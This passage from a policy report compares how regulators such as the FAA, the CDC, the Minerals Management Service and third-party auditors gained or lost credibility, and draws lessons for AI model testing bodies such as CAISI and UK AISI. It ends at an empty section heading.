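A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation, warning that radical change "could undermine the collaboration and expertise" behind aviation's safety record, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. Only one passenger died on US airlines between 2010 and 2018, but that record mostly reflected older designs, so it was weak evidence of how well the system would handle new software. It may also have made people complacent. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing its engineers warned that checking Boeing's work after approval would miss unsafe designs.

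### From the two crashes to the missing bolts

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that automatically pushes the nose down, on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

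China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did on March 13, 2019. Foreign regulators had usually followed the FAA on American aircraft, so their decision not to wait is the clearest sign of how much trust the FAA had lost. Europe's regulator also conducted its own review before letting the MAX return in January 2021. Chinese airlines didn't fly it again until 2023, more than two years after the FAA cleared it, although bad relations with the United States may explain part of that delay.

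Many of the FAA's own employees had lost confidence too. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 54% of respondents in its aircraft certification service thought the agency delegated work inappropriately. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the agency's safety staff answered the survey, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

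The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took up a reform bill in September 2020 (*Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup*, 2020), and Congress passed a version of it that December. The law requires the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it at large manufacturers, and forbids companies to interfere with their work. Manufacturers must tell the agency about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on those systems.

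On January 5, 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had left out four bolts. This time the FAA acted quickly, grounding 171 aircraft the next day, and it later capped Boeing's production. But it had overlooked poor work in the factory for years. Its head, Mike Whitaker, admitted to senators that June that its approach had been "too hands-off" and had relied too much on checking paperwork. Accident investigators also criticised the agency's surveillance in their 2025 report.

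In September 2025 the FAA gave Boeing back some of the authority it had lost. Boeing and the FAA would issue the final safety certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare what the two sets of inspectors find, and so check delegated work with little extra effort.

### The agency that sold the oil and inspected the rigs

The Minerals Management Service collected the government's income from offshore oil and also regulated the safety of the rigs. The Reagan administration, which wanted more domestic oil and less regulation, created it in 1982. A case study by the University of Vermont (2021) notes that the heads of the revenue and offshore divisions reported to the same director, who therefore had to answer for both income and safety.

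On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and oil poured into the sea for 87 days. President Obama appointed a commission to find out why. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports the commission's conclusion that the federal agency regulating the industry had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" and lacked money, expertise and adequate rules. Companies had moved into deeper water with more complicated methods, and Grossman (2011) quotes the commission's finding that the resulting risks "were not matched by greater, more sophisticated oversight".

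The agency knew little about the work it approved. Hours before the explosion, the crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was leaking. The agency's rules didn't require this test or explain how to do it. The agency had also approved a Gulf oil spill plan with errors that any careful reader who knew the Gulf would have noticed. In the plan, BP, the well's operator, listed walruses among the local wildlife and named a scientist who had been dead for years as an expert to call.

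The agency also depended on the industry for technical rules. *API is compromised says Deepwater report*, from Oil Change International, a group that campaigns against fossil fuels, highlights the commission's concern that the oil companies' lobbying association also wrote safety standards for offshore drilling. Before the disaster, outside scrutiny of the agency focused mostly on its ethics. In 2008 government investigators reported that some of its revenue staff had taken gifts from oil companies and had used drugs and had sex with those companies' employees. That scandal drew much more attention than the agency's shortage of people who understood deep wells.

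After the explosion, the government stopped new deepwater drilling for about five months, so it no longer relied on permits its own agency had issued. It renamed the agency within two months of the explosion. By October 2011 it had split the agency's work among three bodies, one to collect revenue, one to lease the seabed and one to enforce safety rules.

Bob Graham, who co-chaired the commission on the Macondo blowout, said that regulators had lacked "the capacity and will" to demand high standards, according to University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (2011). Splitting up the regulator addressed the lack of will but did not provide more engineers. In 2011 Congress's audit office added the government's management of oil and gas to its list of high-risk programmes, partly because the government had trouble hiring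 and keeping skilled staff. More than a decade later, the National Academies' *Incentives of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry Regulatory Structure* (2023) was still examining how regulation could encourage companies to reduce the danger.

### Comparing the agencies

| | FDA and thalidomide | FDA and aducanumab | Food Standards Agency | FAA and the 737 MAX | Minerals Management Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
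| Skill in-house | Good | Good, but managers overrode it | Good on cattle disease | Too few experienced engineers | Poor |
| Conflicting missions | Few | Speed against proof | Few, after the split from farming | Safety against Boeing's schedule | Revenue against safety |
| Openness about error | Little to admit | Partial | High | Late | Low |
| Visible correct refusal | Yes | No | None as famous | No | No |
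| Control of delegated work | Poor for drug samples | Blurred by the joint paper | Shared with local councils | Poor | Poor |

Technical skill seems necessary for credibility but not sufficient. The Minerals Management Service lacked it, and no reorganisation could make up for that. The FDA's statisticians had sound doubts about aducanumab, as did the FAA's engineers about delegation, but managers at both agencies went ahead anyway. Kelsey was no more expert than those statisticians, but her superiors backed her.

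Relieving a safety regulator of its legal duty to promote the industry looks useful but may not be enough. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, two decades before the agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Officials, like the bank supervisors in New York, can still come to share the priorities of a company they deal with every day.

A correct refusal is evidence of competence because a weak agency is less likely to produce one. In the earlier example, a competent tester fails 90% of unsafe models and a weak one fails 30%. An observer who starts at even odds and sees the tester fail one model should be 75% sure that the tester is competent. That one result offsets the doubt built up by about 17 passes.

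These cases can't prove which of the five features matters most. They are famous because something dramatic happened, and agencies with the same weaknesses but better luck don't appear in the table. If most regulators have conflicting missions, most disasters will happen under regulators with conflicting missions, even if the conflict does no harm. Investigators also knew the outcome when they wrote the official inquiries, which makes warnings look clearer than they did at the time. Politics might have seemed more important with a different choice of agencies, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

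The measures of credibility also differ too much to rank the agencies by. They include a unanimous vote in Congress, a drug that nobody buys and an aircraft that other countries ground.

### What carries over to AI

The problem with delegated work at Boeing applies most directly to AI, because California and New York rely heavily on developers to test their own models and report the results. Boeing's simulator test hurt nobody, so a duty to report incidents might not have covered it. An AI oversight body would also need reports of worrying test results, and its staff would need to talk to the company's testers without going through managers. AI developers' staff may have even more discretion than Boeing's did, because there are far fewer settled standards for what a safe model must do.

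The MAX also shows the danger of checking only what has changed. The FAA certified it as a modification of an older aircraft, and the international review warned that a seemingly small change can affect the whole aircraft and its crew. AI developers often build a new model on the last one, which makes it tempting to repeat only a few old tests. They can also alter a model after outsiders have tested it, as Boeing altered MCAS. A test report should therefore identify the exact version tested, and the developer should have to disclose later changes.

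AI evaluators work under much greater time pressure. The FDA's reviewers had 10 months to review an ordinary drug, while UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days. The study of drug deadlines would be most relevant to an agency that had to approve or reject a model before the company's chosen launch date.

All three main government bodies also face conflicting goals. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American business, UK AISI belongs to one that promotes British technology, and the EU AI Office is itself supposed to encourage the use of AI. None of them collects money from the models it tests, so the conflict is milder than the one at the Minerals Management Service. It is closer to the one at Britain's old agriculture ministry, where officials said too little about a risk without being corrupt.

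AI oversight bodies will find it harder to earn credibility by refusing a product, as Kelsey did with thalidomide. The world learned that she was right because other countries had approved the drug and their children suffered. If every country kept a dangerous AI model off the market, nobody would see the harm it would have done, and the developer could say that the testers had been too cautious. Kelsey could not have proved the danger by giving the drug to pregnant women, but AI testers can demonstrate some dangers safely, as UK AISI did when it let models attack a simulated network. Such tests work well for hacking but less well for harm that is rare or builds up slowly among millions of users.

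Kelsey's first doubts also took 22 months to become front-page news, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. An AI oversight body may have to build its reputation from many small predictions instead. For example, it could publish how long it expects a new model's safeguards to survive attacks by outsiders, and then report how often it was right.

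## What political control does to a technical body

An oversight body can build a record of published predictions only if its political superiors let it publish. In 2026, CAISI lost two directors and some of its freedom to publish, and much of what the public knows about the reasons comes from anonymous sources.

### Two directors in three months

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Burns started on a Monday and was gone by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a Washington Post report in which anonymous sources said the White House had forced Burns out because officials were worried about Burns's time at Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company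 a national security risk.

Commerce described the episode more gently. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns and said only that the department had changed its mind while Burns was still completing the paperwork. Commerce appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term.

The centre tests Anthropic's models, so it is reasonable to keep a recent Anthropic employee out of the job. But Burns could have stayed out of those tests, and the centre's head of AI safety used to work at OpenAI. If the objection was to Anthropic's dispute with the government, anyone thinking of joining the centre now has to consider whether a former employer might fall out with the president.

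Fall resigned on July 20. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce official saying the appointment had always been temporary, although the department's April announcement had simply called Fall "the next Director". The department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still doing Fall's job as well as his own.

### The instruction to stop publishing

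Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported, again from unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. Officials feared that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

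The security argument for withholding a report is strong when the report explains how a model broke into a network, but much weaker when it gives only the model's score. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made a similar distinction on June 26 in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). He supported the administration's security aims but asked it to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", because outside researchers build on the centre's results and the centre had exposed weaknesses in Chinese models.

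The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST's list of the centre's output includes guidance documents and assessments of Chinese models from after June. One of these, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out on July 23. Officials were evidently willing to publish its finding that American models were better at hacking. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed 17 on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

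The list has no report since June that is mainly about an American model. The latest is a joint test with Britain from when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. Because there were very few such reports before June either, outsiders can't tell how much the instruction held back. The pattern is a problem anyway, because a body that tests every model but publishes only its reports on foreign ones could be accurate in every report and still be no help to someone choosing between two American models.

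Even the reports on Chinese models may now cover less. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited press reports that the centre no longer published results on whether these models repeat Communist Party propaganda. The administration itself had told the centre, in the AI Action Plan, to publish such results "as appropriate".

### Questions, a new name and an informal boss

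In a letter of August 13, Khanna asked the commerce secretary to justify the changes of director, the missing web pages and the blocked reports. Earlier that month, a group of senators had asked the White House how it assessed models and decided to limit access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026).

The centre then got its third name in three years, which replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page from Trump's first term, was last modified on September 30, 2026, the day after Trump announced the accord with AI companies. The new name doesn't make the centre's tests any worse, but its draft guide to uplift now has "SI" in the title, a term that few researchers elsewhere use. A reader could reasonably wonder what else in the centre's work the president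 decides.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information on October 12. A White House official had told the site that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A senior Commerce official added that the commerce secretary had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre, which would be around the time Burns left. In November the Associated Press published its story about the informal reporting line, based on accounts from two former officials.

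These people all spoke anonymously, but they came from the White House, the Commerce Department and outside the government, and their accounts broadly agree. So the White House very probably has a direct say in the centre's work, though how it uses that say is much less certain.

The administration's stated reason is poor coordination, which has some merit. Some officials thought the executive order had given other agencies work that CAISI was already doing. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the company to withdraw it in June, but that the results had little influence on the decision. The White House might at least consider the findings of testers who report to it.

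Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan" experts in such institutions. The informality of the arrangement is also a problem, because there may be no record that anyone asked for a change to a report. If the president published an order putting the centre under a White House office, Congress would know whom to question when a report changed.

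### The CDC's failed test

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has experienced more political control than CAISI, and pollsters have measured how public trust in the agency changed.

The CDC's troubles in the pandemic began with a technical failure. In January 2020 the agency designed a test for the new coronavirus, and in early February it sent kits to state laboratories. Many of the laboratories got positive results from samples that contained no virus. CDC scientists later traced the fault to contamination in one component and a design flaw in another. The agency did not give the laboratories a workaround until late February, and in the meantime the FDA's emergency rules kept most laboratories from using their own tests. There is no good evidence that politicians caused the mistakes in the laboratory.

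A few months later, political appointees at the health department, the CDC's parent, demanded to see and change the agency's weekly scientific reports. A House subcommittee led by Democrats later counted 19 publications that officials had tried to alter, delay or block, sometimes successfully. In August 2020, guidance appeared on the CDC's website that people without symptoms didn't necessarily need a test after contact with someone infected. The New York Times reported that the health department had posted it over the objections of CDC scientists. The CDC reversed the guidance in September. Robert Redfield, the CDC's director, told senators that nobody had compromised the integrity of the weekly reports.

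Someone reading the August advice couldn't tell whether the scientists had made a mistake, learned something new or been overruled, which is why competence and politics are so hard to separate in the CDC's record. The failed test also made interference easier to defend, because an appointee who wanted to overrule the scientists could point out that they had been badly wrong in February.

The problem arose under both parties. In early 2021, under Biden, the CDC adopted some wording that a teachers' union had suggested for its guidance on reopening schools. Agencies routinely consult the people they affect, but many Republicans saw this as capture. In 2022 Biden's CDC director, Rochelle Walensky, admitted to "some pretty dramatic, pretty public mistakes", from testing to communication.

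### New leaders and falling trust

In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. Susan Monarez became the CDC's director at the end of July, and the White House fired her four weeks later. She told the Senate that Kennedy had wanted her to approve vaccine recommendations in advance and to dismiss career scientists without cause. Kennedy disputed her account and said she had told him she wasn't trustworthy. Several of the agency's most senior scientists resigned. The deputy health secretary took over as acting director, and the head of the National Institutes of Health replaced him in February 2026.

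In November 2025 the CDC also changed its web page on autism to say that the statement that vaccines don't cause autism is not "evidence-based". Large studies in several countries had found no link.

KFF, a health research organisation, found that in April 2020, after the CDC's failed test had been in the news for weeks, 83% of Americans still trusted the agency's information on the coronavirus at least a fair amount. By September, 67% did. Among Republicans the share fell from 90% to 60%, a much bigger drop than among Democrats. People often trust institutions more early in a crisis, so some decline was likely anyway. But the timing suggests that the public fight between the president and the scientists reduced trust in the agency more than the failed test did.

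By January 2026, 47% trusted the CDC's information on vaccines, including about 55% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans. The early 2020 survey asked a different question, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, Republicans' trust was far below its early 2020 level, even though a Republican president had put his own people in charge. Political control seems to have led many Democrats to stop trusting the agency without winning back most Republicans.

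### What the vaccine experiments found

Experiments can separate influences that occurred together in the CDC's history. In July 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine existed, Sarah Kreps and colleagues asked 1,971 US adults to choose between hypothetical ones (*Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, 2020). They varied each vaccine's features at random to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose that vaccine.

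| Change in the vaccine | Change in the chance of picking it |
|---|---|
| 90% effective instead of 50% | +16 points |
| The CDC endorses it instead of President Trump | +9 points |
| Serious side effects in 1 in 1,000,000 people instead of 1 in 10,000 | +7 points |
| The World Health Organization endorses it instead of President Trump | +6 points |
| Emergency authorisation by the FDA instead of full approval | −3 points |

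In a vaccine experiment, replacing President Trump with the CDC as the endorser increased a vaccine's appeal slightly more than making serious side effects a hundred times rarer. The form of approval mattered much less. Every vaccine had one of three endorsers, though, so we can't tell from the experiment whether Trump's support put people off or the CDC's attracted them. The results are also averages, which can hide large differences between supporters of different parties.

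In *Timing of COVID-19 vaccine approval and endorsement by public figures* (2021), Scott Bokemper and colleagues tested whether the date of a vaccine's approval affected public confidence in it. Some people read that the government had approved a vaccine a week before the 2020 presidential election, and others read that it had done so a week after. Those given the earlier date had less confidence in the vaccine and were less willing to take it. Only the date differed, so people must have treated it as a sign of political pressure. In a second experiment, an endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, made people more willing to take a vaccine.

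Politicians can also make a technical verdict more believable to their own supporters. In 2021 Sophia Pink and colleagues showed unvaccinated Republicans a video in which Trump and other leading Republicans endorsed vaccination. These viewers' intention to get vaccinated was about 7% higher than that of people who saw Democrats endorse it, and almost 6% higher than that of people who saw a neutral video. A president who backs an honest test result could likewise make an AI tester more believable to the president's supporters.

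All of these experiments measured what people said they would do, which isn't always what they do. Vaccination is also a personal choice about a familiar kind of product, whereas most people will never have to decide whether to accept a particular AI test, and few have heard of the body that ran it.

A dispute in 2020 tested whether a technical body could resist political control by publishing its criteria. The FDA wanted Covid-19 vaccine makers to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose, which would rule out approval before the election. The White House held up the formal guidance. On October 6 the FDA published the criteria anyway, in a briefing document for its outside advisers, and the White House gave way the same day. Pew found that the share of Americans who would probably or definitely get vaccinated rose from 51% in September to 60% in November.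 Excellent trial results also came out that November, so the rise can't all be credited to the FDA.

### What interference does to the experts

Political control may also make a technical body less skilled. Sean Gailmard and John Patty explained why in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007). Government salaries barely reward expertise, so officials acquire it mainly to influence decisions. Officials who don't expect to have any influence will stop learning.

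Suppose an official needs 100 hours of free time to master a new testing method, and would gladly give up 300 hours to have a finding change a decision. If superiors act on half of such findings, learning the method is worth 150 hours to the official, who will do it. If political interference cuts that share to a quarter, learning it is worth only 75 hours, and the official probably won't. The body's tests then get worse, which gives politicians a better excuse to ignore them.

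Mark Richardson's *Politicization and Expertise* (2019), which uses a 2014 survey of senior US federal officials, links political control of policy to career officials being more willing to leave and investing less in their own expertise. This does not show that political control caused either response, because the officials described their own behaviour at a single moment. Unhappy officials may also be quicker to see politics behind decisions they dislike.

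*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), by Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Civil servants didn't leave in greater numbers when the other party won the White House, but their work suffered. When a purchasing officer's party was out of power, cost overruns on that officer's contracts were 8% higher than the average overrun, which the economists attribute to lower morale. The data predate the dismissals of 2025, and a purchasing officer would have fewer tempting job offers than an AI tester who could double their salary by leaving.

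### The protections that remain

*Trump v. Slaughter* lets a president dismiss almost any agency head at will, so a technical body in the US government needs some other protection from political control. Civil service rules may protect testers' jobs, but they don't stop a president from choosing whom the testers report to. The three CAISI officials could keep their jobs, pay and pensions while working directly for the White House.

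A legal duty to publish every score by a fixed date would probably do more. The AI Action Plan's instruction to publish "as appropriate" left officials free to publish nothing. The FDA's success in October 2020 depended on its routine of publishing the papers it gives its advisers, which the White House would have had to interrupt publicly.

Several sources of funding help only if no single authority controls them all. CAISI's regular budget and its temporary loan both come from the federal government. Private donors could make up for a cut, but the richest ones with an interest in AI testing are the companies whose models the centre tests. It would be safer to share the work with outside groups that have their own funding. The centre already has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and a president can't order a nonprofit's staff to report to the White House.

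A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's duties into law. Transformer argues that this would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre. It wouldn't necessarily protect the person in charge. Monarez was the first CDC director to need the Senate's approval, and she lasted four weeks. The Senate questioned her under oath afterwards, so the public heard her side within a month. Khanna could only send a letter, because a member of the minority can't compel officials to answer. Pressure from both parties is harder to ignore. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes a letter in which a Democratic and a Republican senator pressed the White House on AI safety.

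After the CDC changed its vaccine advice, the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule for children in 2025, and California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to make joint recommendations. They could do this because the studies behind the advice were public. The developer holds most of the evidence about an unreleased AI model, so a second opinion has to come from another body with access to that evidence.

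UK AISI is the obvious candidate for a foreign tester. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that it found and none that CAISI found. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, officials secretly changed a third of the tester's fails to passes, which raised the chance that a passed model was unsafe from 1.1% to 4.3%. If an equally good foreign tester examined the same models and published everything, that chance would fall back to 1.1%, even if it missed the same unsafe models as the American tester. If its misses were unrelated to the American tester's, the chance would be about 0.4%.

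But the US government can also decide whether foreign testers have access to an American model. In June 2026, it abruptly banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). A similar ban could shut out British testers just when an independent opinion would be most useful.

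## Do auditors report truthfully when the audited company pays?

A company that pays for its own audit can hire a more lenient auditor next time, so private auditors can face pressure to soften their reports even though a president can't order them to. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor. The auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollution in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and send the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

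The regulator, the auditors and the factories all thought the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. An auditor could lose its certificate for a false report and couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. A factory that sent no report risked losing its water and electricity. But a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), and factories paid 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

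Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories around the state's two largest cities and chose 233 of them at random for four changes:

- Assignment: the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- Payment: a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements.
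- Re-checks: engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within two weeks and without warning.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000 and the rest earned 40,000.

The other 240 factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of these factories so the economists could compare the auditors' reports with actual conditions.

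| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of soot and dust that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings of soot and dust that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for soot and dust, while the colleges found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

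Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit when it worked under the new system, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11.

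The experiment shows that the four changes worked in combination, but not how much each one contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. The data provide limited evidence about two of the changes. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the old one. The timing suggests that the pay caused the rise, though something else might have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate after a re-check. The data don't isolate the effect of random assignment or central payment.

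Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even with re-checks. If the state assigned auditors but the fee didn't cover the laboratory work, the auditors would have to invent readings or lose money.

### When borrowers began to pay for their credit ratings

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these grades, but Moody's started charging the borrowers in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the four-year gap to study how charging borrowers affected the ratings.

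When Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings and S&P did not, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match. The average rise was only about a fifth of a rating category, but Jiang and colleagues estimate that it saved an issuer $51,000 a year in interest, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating.

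The study can't show which ratings were more accurate, and S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. But if S&P had only been correcting for that, it would have had no obvious reason to favour the bonds where its conflict of interest was strongest.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that charging borrowers for credit ratings produces less biased ratings than the alternatives, and that even in the 2008 financial crisis, securities with higher ratings defaulted less often. That shows the agencies ranked securities in roughly the right order, but they could still have rated all of them too generously.

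If someone other than the audited company pays, auditors may favour that payer instead. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that people acting as raters leaned towards what a paying investor would want, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. If insurers paid for AI audits, for example, they might prefer harsh reports that justified higher premiums.

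### What competition did to vehicle tests

New York State requires cars to have regular emissions tests at private garages that it licenses. The state fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010.

Garages with more rivals nearby passed a larger share of cars, even after the researchers accounted for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. On average, 7,000 of every 100,000 cars failed. One more garage within about two city blocks reduced that number by at least 70, or 1%. The effect shrank with each additional rival but continued up to the sixth.

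Garages had a financial motive to be lenient. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer could spend more than $2,000 a year on repairs. Garages that tested only one organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, had no customers to lose, and nearby rivals didn't make them more lenient. Garages less than a year old responded most strongly to competition.

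This wasn't an experiment, so something else about crowded areas could have raised the pass rate. But the effect was strongest for older cars, whose results were easier to fake, which makes cheating the most likely explanation.

Hadfield and Clark's proposed market for AI regulation is much like New York's system, and it relies on the threat of losing a licence to keep firms from competing by being lenient. New York made the same threat. In 2010 it inspected garages nearly 7,000 times, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition still made garages more lenient, so a market for AI audits would need more than a licensing office. Most AI auditors would also be new firms looking for their first clients, like the garages that most readily became lenient under competition.

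The problem is worse when an auditor has few clients. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in a developer's safeguards. If it reports the fault, it has a 30% chance of losing the client and $10 million in future profit, an average cost of $3 million. If it hides the fault, it has a 20% chance of being caught in a re-check and losing its licence.

| Auditor's position | Expected cost of reporting the fault | Expected cost of hiding it | Pays to be honest? |
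|---|---|---|---|
| Two such clients, who can leave | $3 million | $4 million | Yes |
| One such client, who can leave | $3 million | $2 million | No |
| One such client, who can't leave | Nothing | $2 million | Yes |

An auditor with one client loses less if its licence is revoked than an auditor with many, so the same re-checks deter it less. If the state chose each developer's auditor and the developer couldn't dismiss it, even rare re-checks could be enough to deter false reports, unless the developer found another way to reward the auditor.

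### Arthur Andersen and the inspectors of auditors

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an American energy company that hid huge debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing. Andersen wasn't careful enough, even though it had a great deal to lose from a scandal.

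Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can fine or ban them. Congress also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress decided against it.

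The board's inspections seem to help. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Auditors whom the board could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business than auditors in countries that kept its inspectors out. But in 2023 the board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits it reviewed. It picks some audits because they are risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

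The board's position has weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the proposal didn't pass the Senate. The SEC then replaced most of the board's members and cut its 2026 budget by about 9%. The SEC can dismiss board members at will, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss the SEC's commissioners. A similar board for AI auditors would be just as exposed to political control, even if every auditor were private.

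### Breast implants that passed their inspections

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. European law let PIP choose and pay its own private certifier, and it hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. TÜV inspected the factory repeatedly over more than a decade without noticing the fraud. French government inspectors discovered it in 2010.

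TÜV announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. TÜV's job was mainly to check PIP's quality procedures, and it didn't test the implants. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, although they had to act on signs of a problem. French courts later found TÜV negligent, while German courts rejected claims against it. European rules now require a surprise visit at least once every five years.

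Even if TÜV was honest, its certificates were unreliable because PIP controlled what the inspectors saw. An honest AI auditor could face the same problem if it reads a developer's safety policies but can't test the model or search its records.

### Building inspectors before and after Grenfell

Since the 1980s, developers in England have been able to hire a private inspector to check a building instead of using the local council. In 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. The council's own inspectors had approved the tower's flammable cladding, although many people blamed the private inspection system. The public inquiry concluded in 2024 that private inspectors' interest in keeping customers conflicted with their duty to the public, and that councils had a similar conflict because they competed with private inspectors for work. Moving inspections into a public body therefore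 doesn't remove the conflict if the body's budget still depends on pleasing the people it inspects.

Until October 2023, developers of tall residential buildings could choose who checked their work. Now a new state regulator checks it, and they can't start building until it approves the plans. This removed the conflict of interest but caused long delays. The regulator was supposed to decide on new buildings within 12 weeks, but in 2025 many decisions took more than eight months. It didn't have enough inspectors and fire engineers, who were scarce everywhere, and many applications were incomplete. The government promised over 100 extra staff and in January 2026 made the regulator a separate body. A state that took over AI audits without first hiring testers would probably face similar delays.

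### What AI evaluators agree to

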